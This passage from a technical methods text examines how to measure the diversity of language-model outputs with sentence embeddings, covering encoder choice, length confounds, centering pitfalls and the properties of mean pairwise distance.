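Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that the problem comes from training embeddings for one comparison and then using another. If training forces every embedding to have length one, as it normally does for contrastive sentence encoders, the arbitrary rescaling is ruled out because it would change the lengths. Bouhsine concedes that normalizing the vectors to length one after training doesn't help, since the rescaling has already changed their directions. His proof also omits some special cases. For example, the items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71)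 can be rescaled to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length one, but their cosine goes from 0 to 0.5. Each further item adds a condition that the rescaling must satisfy, so with many varied texts these exceptions disappear. The reply therefore holds against this particular form of arbitrariness, for encoders trained on cosines.

A cosine of 0.8 doesn't necessarily have a fixed meaning. The contrastive loss depends only on the differences between similarities, because adding the same amount to every similarity multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. How large those differences need to be depends on the temperature τ. If the true partner's similarity is 0.05 higher than another candidate's, its term in the fraction is e⁵, or about 148, times as large when τ is 0.01, but only e, or about 2.7, times as large when τ is 0.05. With a low τ, training can therefore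 reach a small loss while all the cosines remain in a narrow band near the top of the scale.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, measured the consequences with six encoders and a set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but their cosine values differed greatly. The pairs that one encoder placed near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763, while those that another placed there averaged 0.189. The share of all pairs that reached 0.8 was 82.6% with E5-base, whose developers used a τ of 0.01, and 17.5% with all-mpnet-base-v2.

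Tacheny makes encoders' scores more comparable by fitting, for each encoder, an increasing function from cosine similarity to human rating. This reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. It cannot remove the gap entirely, because an increasing function preserves each encoder's ordering of pairs, and any two of the encoders disagree about which of two pairs is more similar in 8% to 15% of comparisons. The fitted scale also depends on the people who supplied the ratings, and it shifted on datasets with different rating instructions.

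Calibrating cosines with an increasing function preserves the order of individual pairs, but it can change the order of averages over sets. Suppose one set has two pairs with cosines of 0.8 and 0.8, and another has two with 0.95 and 0.6. The first set has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.775. If calibration maps 0.6 to 0.1, 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.95 to 0.9, the averages become 0.2 and 0.5, and the second set looks more repetitive. For the same reason, two encoders that order every pair identically can rank two models' diversity differently.

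### Does changing the encoder change the result?

Experiments that tested this have produced conflicting results. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) ranked sixteen text generators by how closely their output matched a collection of web pages. Twelve were trained models, mostly diffusion language models, which refine many words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The other four were crude programs that strung together common words or phrases. Franca and Tong embedded 1,024 texts from each generator and compared them with 1,024 real ones, using four standard distances between sets of vectors and five encoders: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, all-mpnet-base-v2 and E5.

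With the encoder fixed, the choice of distance hardly affected the ranking, and the four rankings had correlations between 0.922 and 0.997. Changing the encoder moved several trained models substantially, and ELF-M fell from second place to ninth. Part of the agreement between distances must come from the four crude programs, which any sensible distance puts near the bottom, but those programs cannot explain ELF-M's fall.

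Chen and colleagues found much less sensitivity. They computed mean pairwise distance for 5,809 sets of ten answers from 60 conditions (three language models, four datasets and five sampling methods). They repeated the calculation with three encoders.

| Comparison | Rank correlation over 60 conditions | Rank correlation within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 and all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
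| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| BGE-M3 and a language model as judge | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 and the judge | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and the judge | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Three differences between the studies could reconcile them.

The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of encoder. Chen and colleagues used three encoders trained to compare texts, while three of Franca and Tong's five were plain language models without that training. Anisotropy alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Franca and Tong first rescaled the embeddings so that the reference texts varied equally in 128 directions. But those directions can still encode different things in different encoders. A network trained to predict missing words may keep more information about grammar and less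 about subject matter than one trained to match paraphrases.

Correlations are higher when the things being ranked are far apart. Chen and colleagues' conditions ranged from ordinary sampling, which gave highly repetitive answers, to methods designed to force variety. Franca and Tong's trained models all imitated the same kind of web text, and small disagreements between encoders can reorder such close competitors. The within-prompt correlations, which leave out ordinary sampling and compare the other four methods on the same prompt, show that Chen and colleagues' agreement did not come only from easy contrasts between datasets, although those four methods still differed a great deal.

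**Distance to a reference or spread within a set.** Suppose every text from one generator contains the same kind of grammatical error. An encoder that is sensitive to grammar places all of these texts to one side of the human ones, so the generator scores badly on distance to the reference. The spread among its own texts hardly changes, because they all shift together. Many of the features on which encoders disagree therefore have little effect on scores of within-set diversity. Of the three explanations, this one is the most favorable for measuring mode collapse, but neither study varied the three factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

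Other studies of repeated answers also found that their main conclusions held with a different encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their comparison of prompt wordings, replacing OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with Google's embeddinggemma-300m. The five rewordings beat the original prompt in 80% to 92% of the combinations of topic, scale and metric with the first encoder, and in 81% to 96% with the second. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) re-embedded 448,500 texts in thirteen languages. Answers from a language model were more alike than answers from people in every language, and the average gap in cosine similarity was 0.200 with both OpenAI's encoder and Qwen3-Embedding. A measure of shared four-character sequences, which uses no encoder, gave a gap in the same direction in 97.7% of the 299 combinations of model and language. The sizes of the gaps matched less closely,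 with a rank correlation of 0.71.

Franca and Tong found that the choice of distance hardly matters, but *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) found an exception. In its tests with five encoders, several diversity statistics performed much worse with a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with squared distance, than with cosine similarity.

Agreement between encoders is weaker evidence than it seems, because encoders learn from overlapping data with similar objectives and can make the same mistakes. The judge's moderate correlations with the encoders in the table might indicate such a shared mistake, but the judge is also unreliable. When Chen and colleagues had five language models rate the diversity of the same 95 sets on a five-point scale, all five scores fell within one point of each other for only 39% of the sets. The model they used as their main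 judge agreed least with the rest. Random noise does not explain the gap between the judge and the encoders, because each ranked the conditions nearly the same way on two random halves of the prompts. The judge and the encoders appear to measure somewhat different things, and these correlations cannot show which is closer to the kind of diversity a study is meant to measure.

### The known-answer test

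A direct way to test an encoder is to give it sets whose diversity is known in advance. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues ran two such checks on their software. In one, they started with 1,000 lines of news, then mixed in research abstracts, GitHub text and YouTube transcripts in turn, keeping the total at 1,000 lines. Mean pairwise distance rose from 0.812 to 0.952. This is an easy test, since news and GitHub text differ in almost every way, and each added source was also more varied internally than the last.

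Their other check was more tightly controlled. They divided recordings of a fixed list of sentences among two, three, four or five speakers. Every set had the same words, so only the voices could make a difference. With a voice encoder, the mean distance rose from 0.640 for two speakers to 0.774 for three, 0.805 for four and 0.817 for five.

The same design works for ideas in text. It needs sets that differ in the number of ideas and in nothing else:

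1. Write or collect twenty distinct answers to one of the study's prompts, and have a person confirm that they express different ideas. Produce at least nineteen paraphrases of one answer and enough of the others to fill the sets below. Keep length and format constant.
2. Build sets of twenty texts that contain 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 ideas in equal shares, using paraphrases to fill each set. The score should rise at every step.
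3. Hold the ideas fixed and vary the wording, from near-copies to free paraphrases. The score should barely move.
4. Repeat both parts with several random selections of ideas and on several prompts.
5. Run everything again with a second, unrelated encoder.

Su and colleagues use the same principle in EmbDivBench, a benchmark for diversity statistics. Each test compares five sets that differ in one property and is repeated with five random seeds.

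The score in step 2 should not rise in a straight line. Suppose paraphrases of one idea are 0.15 apart on average and texts that express different ideas are 0.55 apart. The mean pairwise distance then depends on how many of the 190 pairs express different ideas.

| Ideas among 20 texts | Pairs that join different ideas | Expected mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.36 |
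| 5 | 84% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.53 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.55 |

Most of the increase comes from the first few ideas, as it did with the speakers. The flattening at the top comes from the statistic, not the encoder. A drop, or no rise from one idea to two, is evidence against the encoder.

Step 3 matters as much as step 2, because an encoder that responds mostly to wording can pass step 2. For example, if an encoder places near-copies of one idea 0.05 apart, free paraphrases 0.30 apart and different ideas 0.55 apart, then twenty free paraphrases of one idea score 0.30, and ten near-copies each of two ideas score 0.31. With this encoder, a model that rewords a single idea gets almost the same score as a model that alternates between two.

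A useful measure of an encoder is the probability that a random pair of texts with the same idea has a higher cosine than a random pair with different ideas. A value of 0.5 means the cosine does no better than chance at separating the two kinds of pair, and 1 means every same-idea pair has a higher cosine than every different-idea pair. Unlike raw cosines, this probability can be compared across encoders because it depends only on the order of the pairs. The test should include hard cases, such as "time is a thief" and "time is a gift", which share most of their words but not their idea. Such pairs are common among answers to a single prompt but would be rare among random pairs from a broad collection of texts.

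To be informative, the second encoder should come from a different developer and use a different underlying network from the first. It also helps if neither encoder shares an ancestor with the models being tested. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* includes BGE-M3 for this reason, since Qwen3-Embedding comes from the same family as one of the models the paper evaluates.

The evaluator should choose both encoders before seeing the study's results and report each one's scores, random-pair average, and performance on the known-answer test. If only one encoder passes the test, its scores deserve more weight. If both pass but rank two models differently, the difference between the models is too small, or depends too much on the kind of variety, for these encoders to settle. Reading the pairs of answers on which the encoders disagree most will often show which kind of variety that is.

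## Controlling for text length and shared directions in the embedding space

The known-answer test holds text length constant, but in practice one model may answer a prompt in 40 words and another in 200. Many encoders produce more similar embeddings for longer texts, regardless of content, so part of the difference between two models' diversity scores may come from length.

The most detailed study of this problem, by Liu and Shu, examines text that people posted on Reddit and Stack Exchange, not language model outputs. The encoder causes the problem, so their tests also work on model outputs. The size of the effect they measured doesn't apply there, so evaluators each need to measure it again.

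### Why longer texts look more alike

An encoder with mean pooling averages the vectors of a text's tokens. If the encoder is anisotropic, all token vectors share a large component, and each also has a component of its own. Averaging preserves the shared component, but the individual components point in different directions and partly cancel. They cancel more in longer texts, which brings the embeddings of those texts closer to the shared direction and therefore to each other.

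Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, turned this into a formula. They treat each token vector as a shared vector μ plus random noise. Let v be the average squared length of the noise. Then:

- The average of n token vectors is μ plus noise with an average squared length of only v/n.
- The squared length of that average is about |μ|² + v/n.
- The dot product of two texts' averages is about |μ|², because the noise in one text is unrelated to the noise in the other.

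Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the expected cosine for texts of m and n tokens:

cosine ≈ 1 / √[(1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)], where ρ = v/|μ|²

The cosine rises with both sequence lengths, m and n, even though the derivation doesn't involve meaning. Mitra and Kumar confirmed this with 200 pairs of sequences of random vectors, without using a language model. For their settings, the formula gives a cosine of 0.71 for two sequences of 100 vectors each and 0.79 for a sequence of 100 and one of 333.

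The effect is largest when the shared part is neither negligible nor overwhelming. The table applies the formula to two texts of equal length.

| ρ | Cosine at 10 tokens | Cosine at 150 tokens | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong shared direction) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 (almost none) | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

Even a small rise can cause problems in the first row, because all differences in meaning have to fit into the narrow range below 1.

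The tokens of a text about rivers all relate to rivers, so they are not independent noise, and averaging doesn't remove what they share. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that changes of subject within a text matter more than its length. They lengthened sentences in different ways and measured the mean pairwise distance between the results. Repeating each sentence up to ten times reduced this distance slowly. Joining each sentence to nine random ones from the same collection of research abstracts reduced it about three times as much. Length still had some effect by itself, which agrees with the finding in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) that pasting a text onto itself raises its similarity to other texts.

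Gao and colleagues' result implies that an answer listing five ideas will tend to lie closer to the common direction than an answer of the same length that develops a single idea, so controlling for length doesn't remove this difference.

Encoders can also be sensitive to length for reasons other than averaging. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, trace part of the problem to attention, the mechanism through which each token's vector takes in information from the others. In longer texts, attention makes the token vectors more similar to one another before they are pooled. Their adjustment to the attention calculation improved scores on two benchmarks by about 1%, so it is unlikely to eliminate the problem.

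### A false trend on Reddit

Liu and Shu began with an earlier study by Liu of two political forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. The study covered 6.06 million comments from 2019 to 2025 and used mean-pooled embeddings from DeBERTa, a language model that was never trained to compare sentences. After December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, the average cosine similarity between conservatives' comments rose 0.0081 above its earlier trend. The average for liberals' comments changed far less. This looked like evidence that AI was making conservatives' writing more uniform.

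To test the measure, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the authors and topics were the same at every length.

| Encoder | Average cosine at 10 words | At 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE-base | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length, with no steady trend | |

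DeBERTa's rise of 0.064 is eight times the reported break. The rise was even larger for BGE-base, which its developers trained to compare sentences, so that kind of training doesn't always prevent the effect. Uncut comments showed the same pattern under DeBERTa. Random pairs averaged 0.879 when both comments had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120.

The average length of conservatives' comments fell from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then levelled off. Shorter comments have lower cosines, so the similarity series followed the same pattern. A trend line fitted to the early years kept falling, so the flat series after 2022 lay above it. In the original analysis, this gap was interpreted as a sudden rise in similarity.

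To estimate how much of the result came from length, Liu and Shu ran a placebo test. They replaced every comment with a random comment of about the same length from any group and any month, which roughly preserved the lengths but not the topics, authors or dates. The shift for conservatives exceeded the shift for liberals by 0.0089 in the real data and by an average of 0.0072, or 81% as much, over fifty repetitions of the placebo.

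Short comments from 2019 and 2024 might still differ in content, so they also ran a simulation with fixed content. They drew every month's comments from one pool of 8,000 long comments and cut them to match the lengths of that month's real comments. The simulation reproduced 78% of the difference under DeBERTa and 96% under BGE. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, the real difference was much smaller, and the simulation reproduced essentially all of it.

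When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant under any of the three encoders. The corrected data did show the two camps' comments moving closer together, but this happened between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT. The statistical test was also too lenient. In simulations with no change in length, it found a significant break in 10% to 15% of runs instead of the expected 5%.

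### Other data and other studies

The same error appeared on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, although lengths there moved in the opposite direction. Liu and Shu analysed 575,000 answers from eight sites. On two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, DeBERTa similarity jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after November 2022. Answers also grew from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. The length-only placebo jumped by more, 1.90 and 2.09 standard deviations respectively, so length was enough to explain the whole change.

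Length also affected the encoders differently on the new texts. With BGE, similarity stayed nearly flat as Stack Exchange answers got longer, although it had risen a lot on Reddit. With all-mpnet-base-v2, similarity fell as answers grew to about 40 words. An evaluator therefore can't look up a correction factor for an encoder, or even assume that longer texts will score as more alike.

Liu and Shu then found 31 other studies that use embedding similarity to measure homogenization. They rated each one's exposure to the problem from its methods, without reanalysing its data. Ten were rated medium or higher, including four of the five that used general language models as encoders. Among studies with sentence encoders or commercial embedding services, none of the 14 that compared groups at one time was at risk, but five of the nine that compared different time periods were.

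One of the exposed studies, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), found that the diversity of model outputs fell significantly over three years of releases. If typical answer length also changed over those years, it could explain some of the trend. The rating doesn't show that the finding is wrong, and comparing answers of equal length would test it.

### Why centering is not a safe cure

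If a shared direction causes the problem, the obvious solution seems to be to remove it by centering, which subtracts the average embedding from every embedding. The results no longer have length one, so researchers usually renormalise them by rescaling each to length one.

Removing the average direction from embeddings can help with other tasks. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, removed it from the outputs of 38 encoders and renormalised. Text classification improved clearly for 29 encoders and got clearly worse for none. Full whitening, a more aggressive treatment that gives every direction equal variance, lowered scores on all five encoders they tried it on.

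Centering has worse side effects in diversity comparisons than in classification, because a diversity comparison depends on how spread out whole groups are, not on telling individual texts apart. One problem is that centering doesn't remove the influence of length. In the truncation test, centered DeBERTa similarity was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each lie in their own region away from the average, so after centering, the short comments look similar to each other, and so do the long ones.

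Centering can also reverse a real difference. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned writers to have access to no story ideas from GPT-4, one idea, or up to five. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were more similar to the other stories in their group. With access to one idea, similarity rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, about a tenth of the range among stories written alone.

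Liu and Shu encoded the stories again with DeBERTa, BGE and all-mpnet-base-v2. With the raw embeddings, writers offered one AI idea still produced more similar stories than people who worked alone, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations in average pairwise similarity across the three encoders. After Liu and Shu centered and renormalised the embeddings, the same stories appeared less similar than those of people who worked alone, by 0.39 standard deviations under BGE, 0.30 under DeBERTa and 0.23 under all-mpnet-base-v2.

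To see how this happens, suppose each of the three groups has two stories, each embedded as two numbers, and both AI-assisted groups have the same pair of embeddings. The average of all six embeddings is (0.82, 0.26).

| | AI-assisted pair | Human-only pair |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | (0.96, 0.28), (0.96, −0.28) | (0.80, 0.60), (0.28, 0.96) |
| Cosine | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| After subtracting the overall average | (0.14, 0.02), (0.14, −0.54) | (−0.02, 0.34), (−0.54, 0.70) |
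| Cosine after centering and renormalising | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Mean squared distance to the pair's own average | 0.078 | 0.100 |

Before centering, the AI-assisted stories are more similar to each other than the human-only stories are. They also make up two thirds of the data, so the overall average lies close to them. Subtracting the average leaves short vectors whose directions depend on small details, and renormalising magnifies those details. For example, (0.14, 0.02) becomes seven times as long. The human-only stories both lie on the same side of the average, so after centering they point in roughly the same direction and look alike.

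The last row doesn't change with centering, because subtracting the same vector from every embedding moves the stories and their average together. Liu and Shu applied a version of this measure to the real stories, using the squared distance from each story to the average of the others in its group, and recovered the original finding under every encoder.

The same reversal could occur in a study of one base model and several tuned versions of it. Most of the pooled answers would come from tuned models, so the overall average would lie among them, and the base model's answers could fall on one side of that average. Centering each model's answers on their own average avoids this but makes the comparison uninformative. In the example, both pairs would then have a cosine of −1, however far apart each pair's two stories were.

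### Correcting for length

The results should describe the encoder by giving the random-pair average and the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along their strongest single direction. On Reddit, that share was 92.5% for DeBERTa, 52.5% for BGE and 12.6% for all-mpnet-base-v2. Liu and Shu also calculated how much of the average cosine comes from the strongest direction, but this separates good encoders from bad ones poorly, since it was 99.9% for DeBERTa and still 94.4% for all-mpnet-base-v2. In most encoders, the strongest direction of the raw embeddings is almost exactly the direction of their average, as Ren and colleagues confirmed. The average cosine of a large set is nearly the squared length of its average embedding.

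One way to control for text length is to compare answers of similar length. Liu and Shu sorted comments into five bands, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. They computed the average cosine within each band and then averaged the five values with equal weight. The bands must be the same for every model.

Suppose a base model gives 40 short answers and 10 long ones, while a tuned model gives 10 short and 40 long. For both models, the average cosine is 0.60 between pairs of short answers, 0.70 between pairs of long ones, and 0.65 between a short and a long one. The overall average is 0.62 for the base model and 0.68 for the tuned one, which would look like a loss of diversity. But the models have the same average cosine within each length band, and both have a banded average of 0.65.

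Each length band must contain enough answers from both models. Liu and Shu required at least five comments in each band. Dividing fifty answers to a prompt among five bands may leave some bands with too few, so two or three wider bands are often more practical. If one model has too few answers in a band, the evaluator should drop that band for both models and report how many answers this excludes.

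**Run the length-only placebo.** It needs no new embeddings. For two models, a suitable version is:

1. Pool both models' answers to all the prompts and sort them into narrow length bins.
2. Replace each answer with a random one from the same bin but a different prompt, drawing equally from both models.
3. Compute the diversity scores of the new sets and the difference between the models.
4. Repeat fifty times and compare the average difference with the real one.

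The equal draw matters because, if nearly all the long answers came from the tuned model, an unrestricted draw would mostly replace tuned answers with other tuned answers. The placebo would reflect the tuned model's style as well as its length. Using different prompts makes the placebo sets more varied than the real ones, so only the difference between the models is informative.

The mean squared distance to the group's average is a good way to measure spread without renormalising. It is the same quantity as the within-model diversity (alpha) that Schaeffer and colleagues used. For equal-sized sets of unit-norm embeddings, it ranks models exactly as mean pairwise distance does. It avoids the errors that centering can introduce, but it is as sensitive to text length as the raw cosine, so it still needs the length bands.

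When two models' answers barely overlap in length, bands and placebos don't work. The evaluator can instead cut all the answers to the same number of words and repeat the comparison at several lengths. If the tuned model's answers are more alike at every length, their greater original length cannot be the reason. But this measures only the openings, where a tuned model may be most formulaic.

### Base models and tuned models

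Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, point out that base models often write shorter answers than tuned ones. If the encoder scores longer texts as more alike, this length difference exaggerates the loss of diversity from tuning. A base model may also fail to stop and write far more than a tuned one, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. D K and Hatzel's base model, for example, overran its word limit.

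Karouzos and colleagues checked whether length affected diversity by comparing tasks. Answers to school maths problems averaged 137 words and had a mean pairwise distance of 0.128, while answers on a test of common misconceptions averaged 142 words and had a mean pairwise distance of 0.262. They concluded that length doesn't systematically predict diversity. However, these figures are averages over all 13 models, so they can't show whether base and tuned answers to the same prompt differed in length.

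Their main result probably doesn't depend on length, for a different reason. They used all-mpnet-base-v2, whose average cosine similarity varied by only 0.026 across all the lengths in Liu and Shu's Reddit test. Their mean pairwise distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 for the two fully tuned ones. To explain that drop, length would need to have had nearly eight times the effect it had on Reddit. This argument is an analogy, because the Reddit pairs were mostly unrelated comments, not answers to one prompt. The stories in their study averaged 704 words, and this encoder normally reads only the first 290 or so, so the story scores may describe only the openings.

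Other researchers control for length when they score stories or train the model. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) assigns each story's diversity score to a decile among stories of the same length, then compares a model's average decile before and after preference tuning. The paper uses measures of vocabulary, but an evaluator could rank each answer's distance from the group average in the same way. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* describes a training penalty that keeps the new model's stories about as long as the original's. This makes later comparisons easier, but only people who train the model themselves can use it.

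*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports average lengths alongside the diversity scores of six models' news summaries. The spread of lengths is also worth reporting, because some users want a model whose answers vary from a line to a page, and comparing only answers of equal length hides that variation.

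## Computing mean pairwise distance

The simplest summary of how far apart a set of embeddings lies is the average distance over all pairs. For n embeddings x₁ to xₙ:

mean pairwise distance = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ))

The sum includes each pair once. The result is 0 when all the answers are identical and 1 when every pair of embeddings is perpendicular. In a typical use from research on preference tuning, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) takes 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, averages the distance over the 120 pairs per prompt, and repeats the calculation with a second encoder.

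Names for the statistic are inconsistent. Su and colleagues found "Remote-Clique" used for both this average and the sum of the distances, which grows with the number of answers. It helps to check which one existing software returns.

### A shortcut for unit vectors

If every embedding has length one, there is no need to compare pairs. Let s be the sum of the n embeddings. Its squared length, |s|², is the sum of the dot products of every embedding with every embedding. That includes n products of an embedding with itself, each equal to 1, and every pair's cosine twice. The mean similarity H is therefore:

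H = (|s|² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The mean pairwise distance is 1 − H, where H is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings. For example, the unit-length embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, so H is about 0.787 and the mean distance is about 0.213. H can also be computed from the sum of the embeddings, without comparing each pair. Here the sum is (2.4, 1.4), and its squared length is 7.72. Subtracting 3, the number of embeddings, and dividing by 6, the number of ordered pairs, also gives about 0.787.

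The cost of comparing pairs grows with the square of n, while the cost of a sum grows only in proportion to n. Liu and Shu used the shortcut on all 6.06 million of their Reddit comments. One group's comments in one month numbered about 18,000 on average, which makes 162 million pairs but only 18,000 vectors to add up. Two related quantities are just as cheap:

- The average distance from answer i to the others is 1 − (xᵢ·s − 1)/(n − 1), so it is easy to list the most unusual answers and read them.
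- The average similarity between two models' answers is the dot product of the two models' average embeddings.

For a given number of answers, H depends only on the length of the average embedding, m = s/n. Written in terms of m, H = (n|m|² − 1)/(n − 1), which is almost exactly |m|² for large n. The average is long when the embeddings point the same way and short when they point in many directions and partly cancel.

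### Rao's quadratic entropy and variance

Ecologists know nearly the same quantity as Rao's quadratic entropy, which C. R. Rao proposed in 1982 as a measure of diversity in biological populations, according to *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025). If pᵢ is the share of species i and dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between species i and j, then:

Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of species, including each species with itself. Q is the expected dissimilarity between two individuals drawn at random with replacement. For a set of n answers, each answer counts as its own species with a share of 1/n, and cosine distance is the dissimilarity. Q is then (n − 1)/n times the mean pairwise distance, and equals 1 − |m|².

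For unit vectors and cosine distance, Q is also the total variance of the embeddings, meaning their mean squared distance from the average embedding. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) shows that Q is twice the variance when the dissimilarity is squared distance, and squared distance between unit vectors is exactly twice their cosine distance. Alpha, beta and gamma are parts of this same quantity, so the alpha of 0.191 that Schaeffer and colleagues found with fifty answers per model converts to a mean cosine of 1 − (50/49) × 0.191 = 0.805.

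Leinster treats Q as the q = 2 member of a family of entropies that account for similarity, and the corresponding effective number is 1/(1 − Q). For nine river answers and one thief answer at distance 1, Q is 0.18 and the effective number is 1.22, the same as the Hill number with q = 2. A Q of 0.191 gives an effective number of 1.24.

### Two sets with the same score

Consider two sets of eight answers to one prompt.

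- **The two-group set** has four copies of one answer and four copies of another, and the two answers have a cosine of 0. Of the 28 pairs, 12 join identical answers at distance 0 and 16 join different answers at distance 1, so the mean pairwise distance is 16/28 = 0.571.
- **The even set** has eight different answers, and every pair has a cosine of 3/7. Every distance is 4/7, so the mean is again 0.571.

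In both sets |s|² is 32, and the average embedding has the same length. Converting to an effective number does not distinguish them either, because Q is 0.5 and the effective number is 2 for both. But a user who sampled eight times would see two different answers in one case and eight in the other.

The statistic measures how tightly the answers cluster around their average, but not how many distinct answers there are. Of Schaeffer and colleagues' twelve topics, the time metaphors had the highest mean cosine similarity, yet they were among the most diverse on two statistics that estimate how many directions the answers vary in. This happened because the small remaining variation around the river metaphor was spread across many directions.

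A mean cosine near 0.8 is ambiguous. It could come from fifty mild rewordings of one answer, where every pair has a cosine of 0.8. It could also come from 43 near-copies with cosines of 0.9 to each other and seven different answers with cosines of 0.5 to every other output, which average 0.795.

The weakness becomes more serious when the statistic is being optimized. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, placed 16 points in a unit square. Putting four points at each corner gave the highest possible average distance, 0.91, while spreading all 16 evenly gave 0.71.

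In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in a language model. They trained it to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 recommendations. With a reward for quality alone, it kept recommending the same city. When they added a reward for average pairwise distance, two major cities dominated.

A model that alternates between two answers scores higher than one that never repeats itself if half the distance between the two answers exceeds the average distance between the other model's answers. The distance is halved because, over many samples, half the pairs match and have a distance of zero. For example, if the two most different answers are 0.60 apart and answers are typically 0.25 apart, the alternating model scores 0.30 and the model that never repeats itself scores 0.25.

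### Outliers and repeated answers

One unusual answer affects n − 1 pairwise distances, whereas replacing an answer with a copy of another reduces only one distance to zero. The table starts from sets in which every pair of answers is 0.20 apart.

| Change to the set | 5 answers | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| One answer becomes a copy of another | 0.180 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
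| One answer becomes an outlier, 0.90 from the rest | 0.480 | 0.340 | 0.228 |

With ten answers, one outlier raises the mean pairwise distance by 70%. The median would stay at 0.20 in all three outlier cases, so a large gap between the mean and the median is a reason to read the most unusual answers.

Answers with low similarity may be failures. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* found low similarity among the outputs of two very small Gemma 3 models in Japanese and Basque, but the outputs were incoherent strings of characters. In the same study, 245 of the 253 pairs of models gave more similar answers than pairs of people did. All eight exceptions involved a very small model whose non-English text was incoherent.

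A repeated answer can even raise the score. The embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) have a mean pairwise distance of 0.533. Replacing the middle one with a copy of the first leaves only two different answers, but the mean rises to 0.667 because the middle answer was fairly close to both of the others. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose as an axiom that replacing a duplicate with a new item should always increase measured diversity, and mean pairwise distance violates it.

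### Variants

Several alternatives use the same embeddings and distances. The two eight-answer sets show which of them add information.

| Statistic | Two-group set | Even set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Mean squared distance to the average embedding | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mean distance to the most central answer | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.571 |
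| Share of pairs with similarity above 0.8 | 43% | 0% |
| Share of pairs with similarity above 0.4 | 43% | 100% |

The mean squared distance to the average embedding is equivalent to Rao's Q, so it cannot distinguish between the sets. Some researchers instead use the medoid, the most central actual answer, which has the advantage of being readable. Su and colleagues also describe a version that takes the 90th percentile of the distances to the average embedding to limit the influence of outliers.

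**Nearest-neighbour distance**, also called Chamfer distance, is a variant that averages the distance from each answer to the closest other answer. It detects local repetition and scores the two-group set zero. However, it also scores zero for a set of 25 different answers that each appear twice. A set of 49 identical answers and one outlier scores slightly higher, though it is far more repetitive.

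Nearest-neighbour distance also falls as the sample grows. Suppose a model chooses evenly among twenty ideas, and two answers are 0.50 apart if their ideas differ and 0 apart if they are the same. The chance that no other answer in the sample shares a given answer's idea is 0.95⁴ (81%) with five answers and 0.95⁴⁹ (8%) with fifty. The expected score drops from 0.41 to 0.04 with no change in the model, so scores from this variant are comparable only between samples of equal size.

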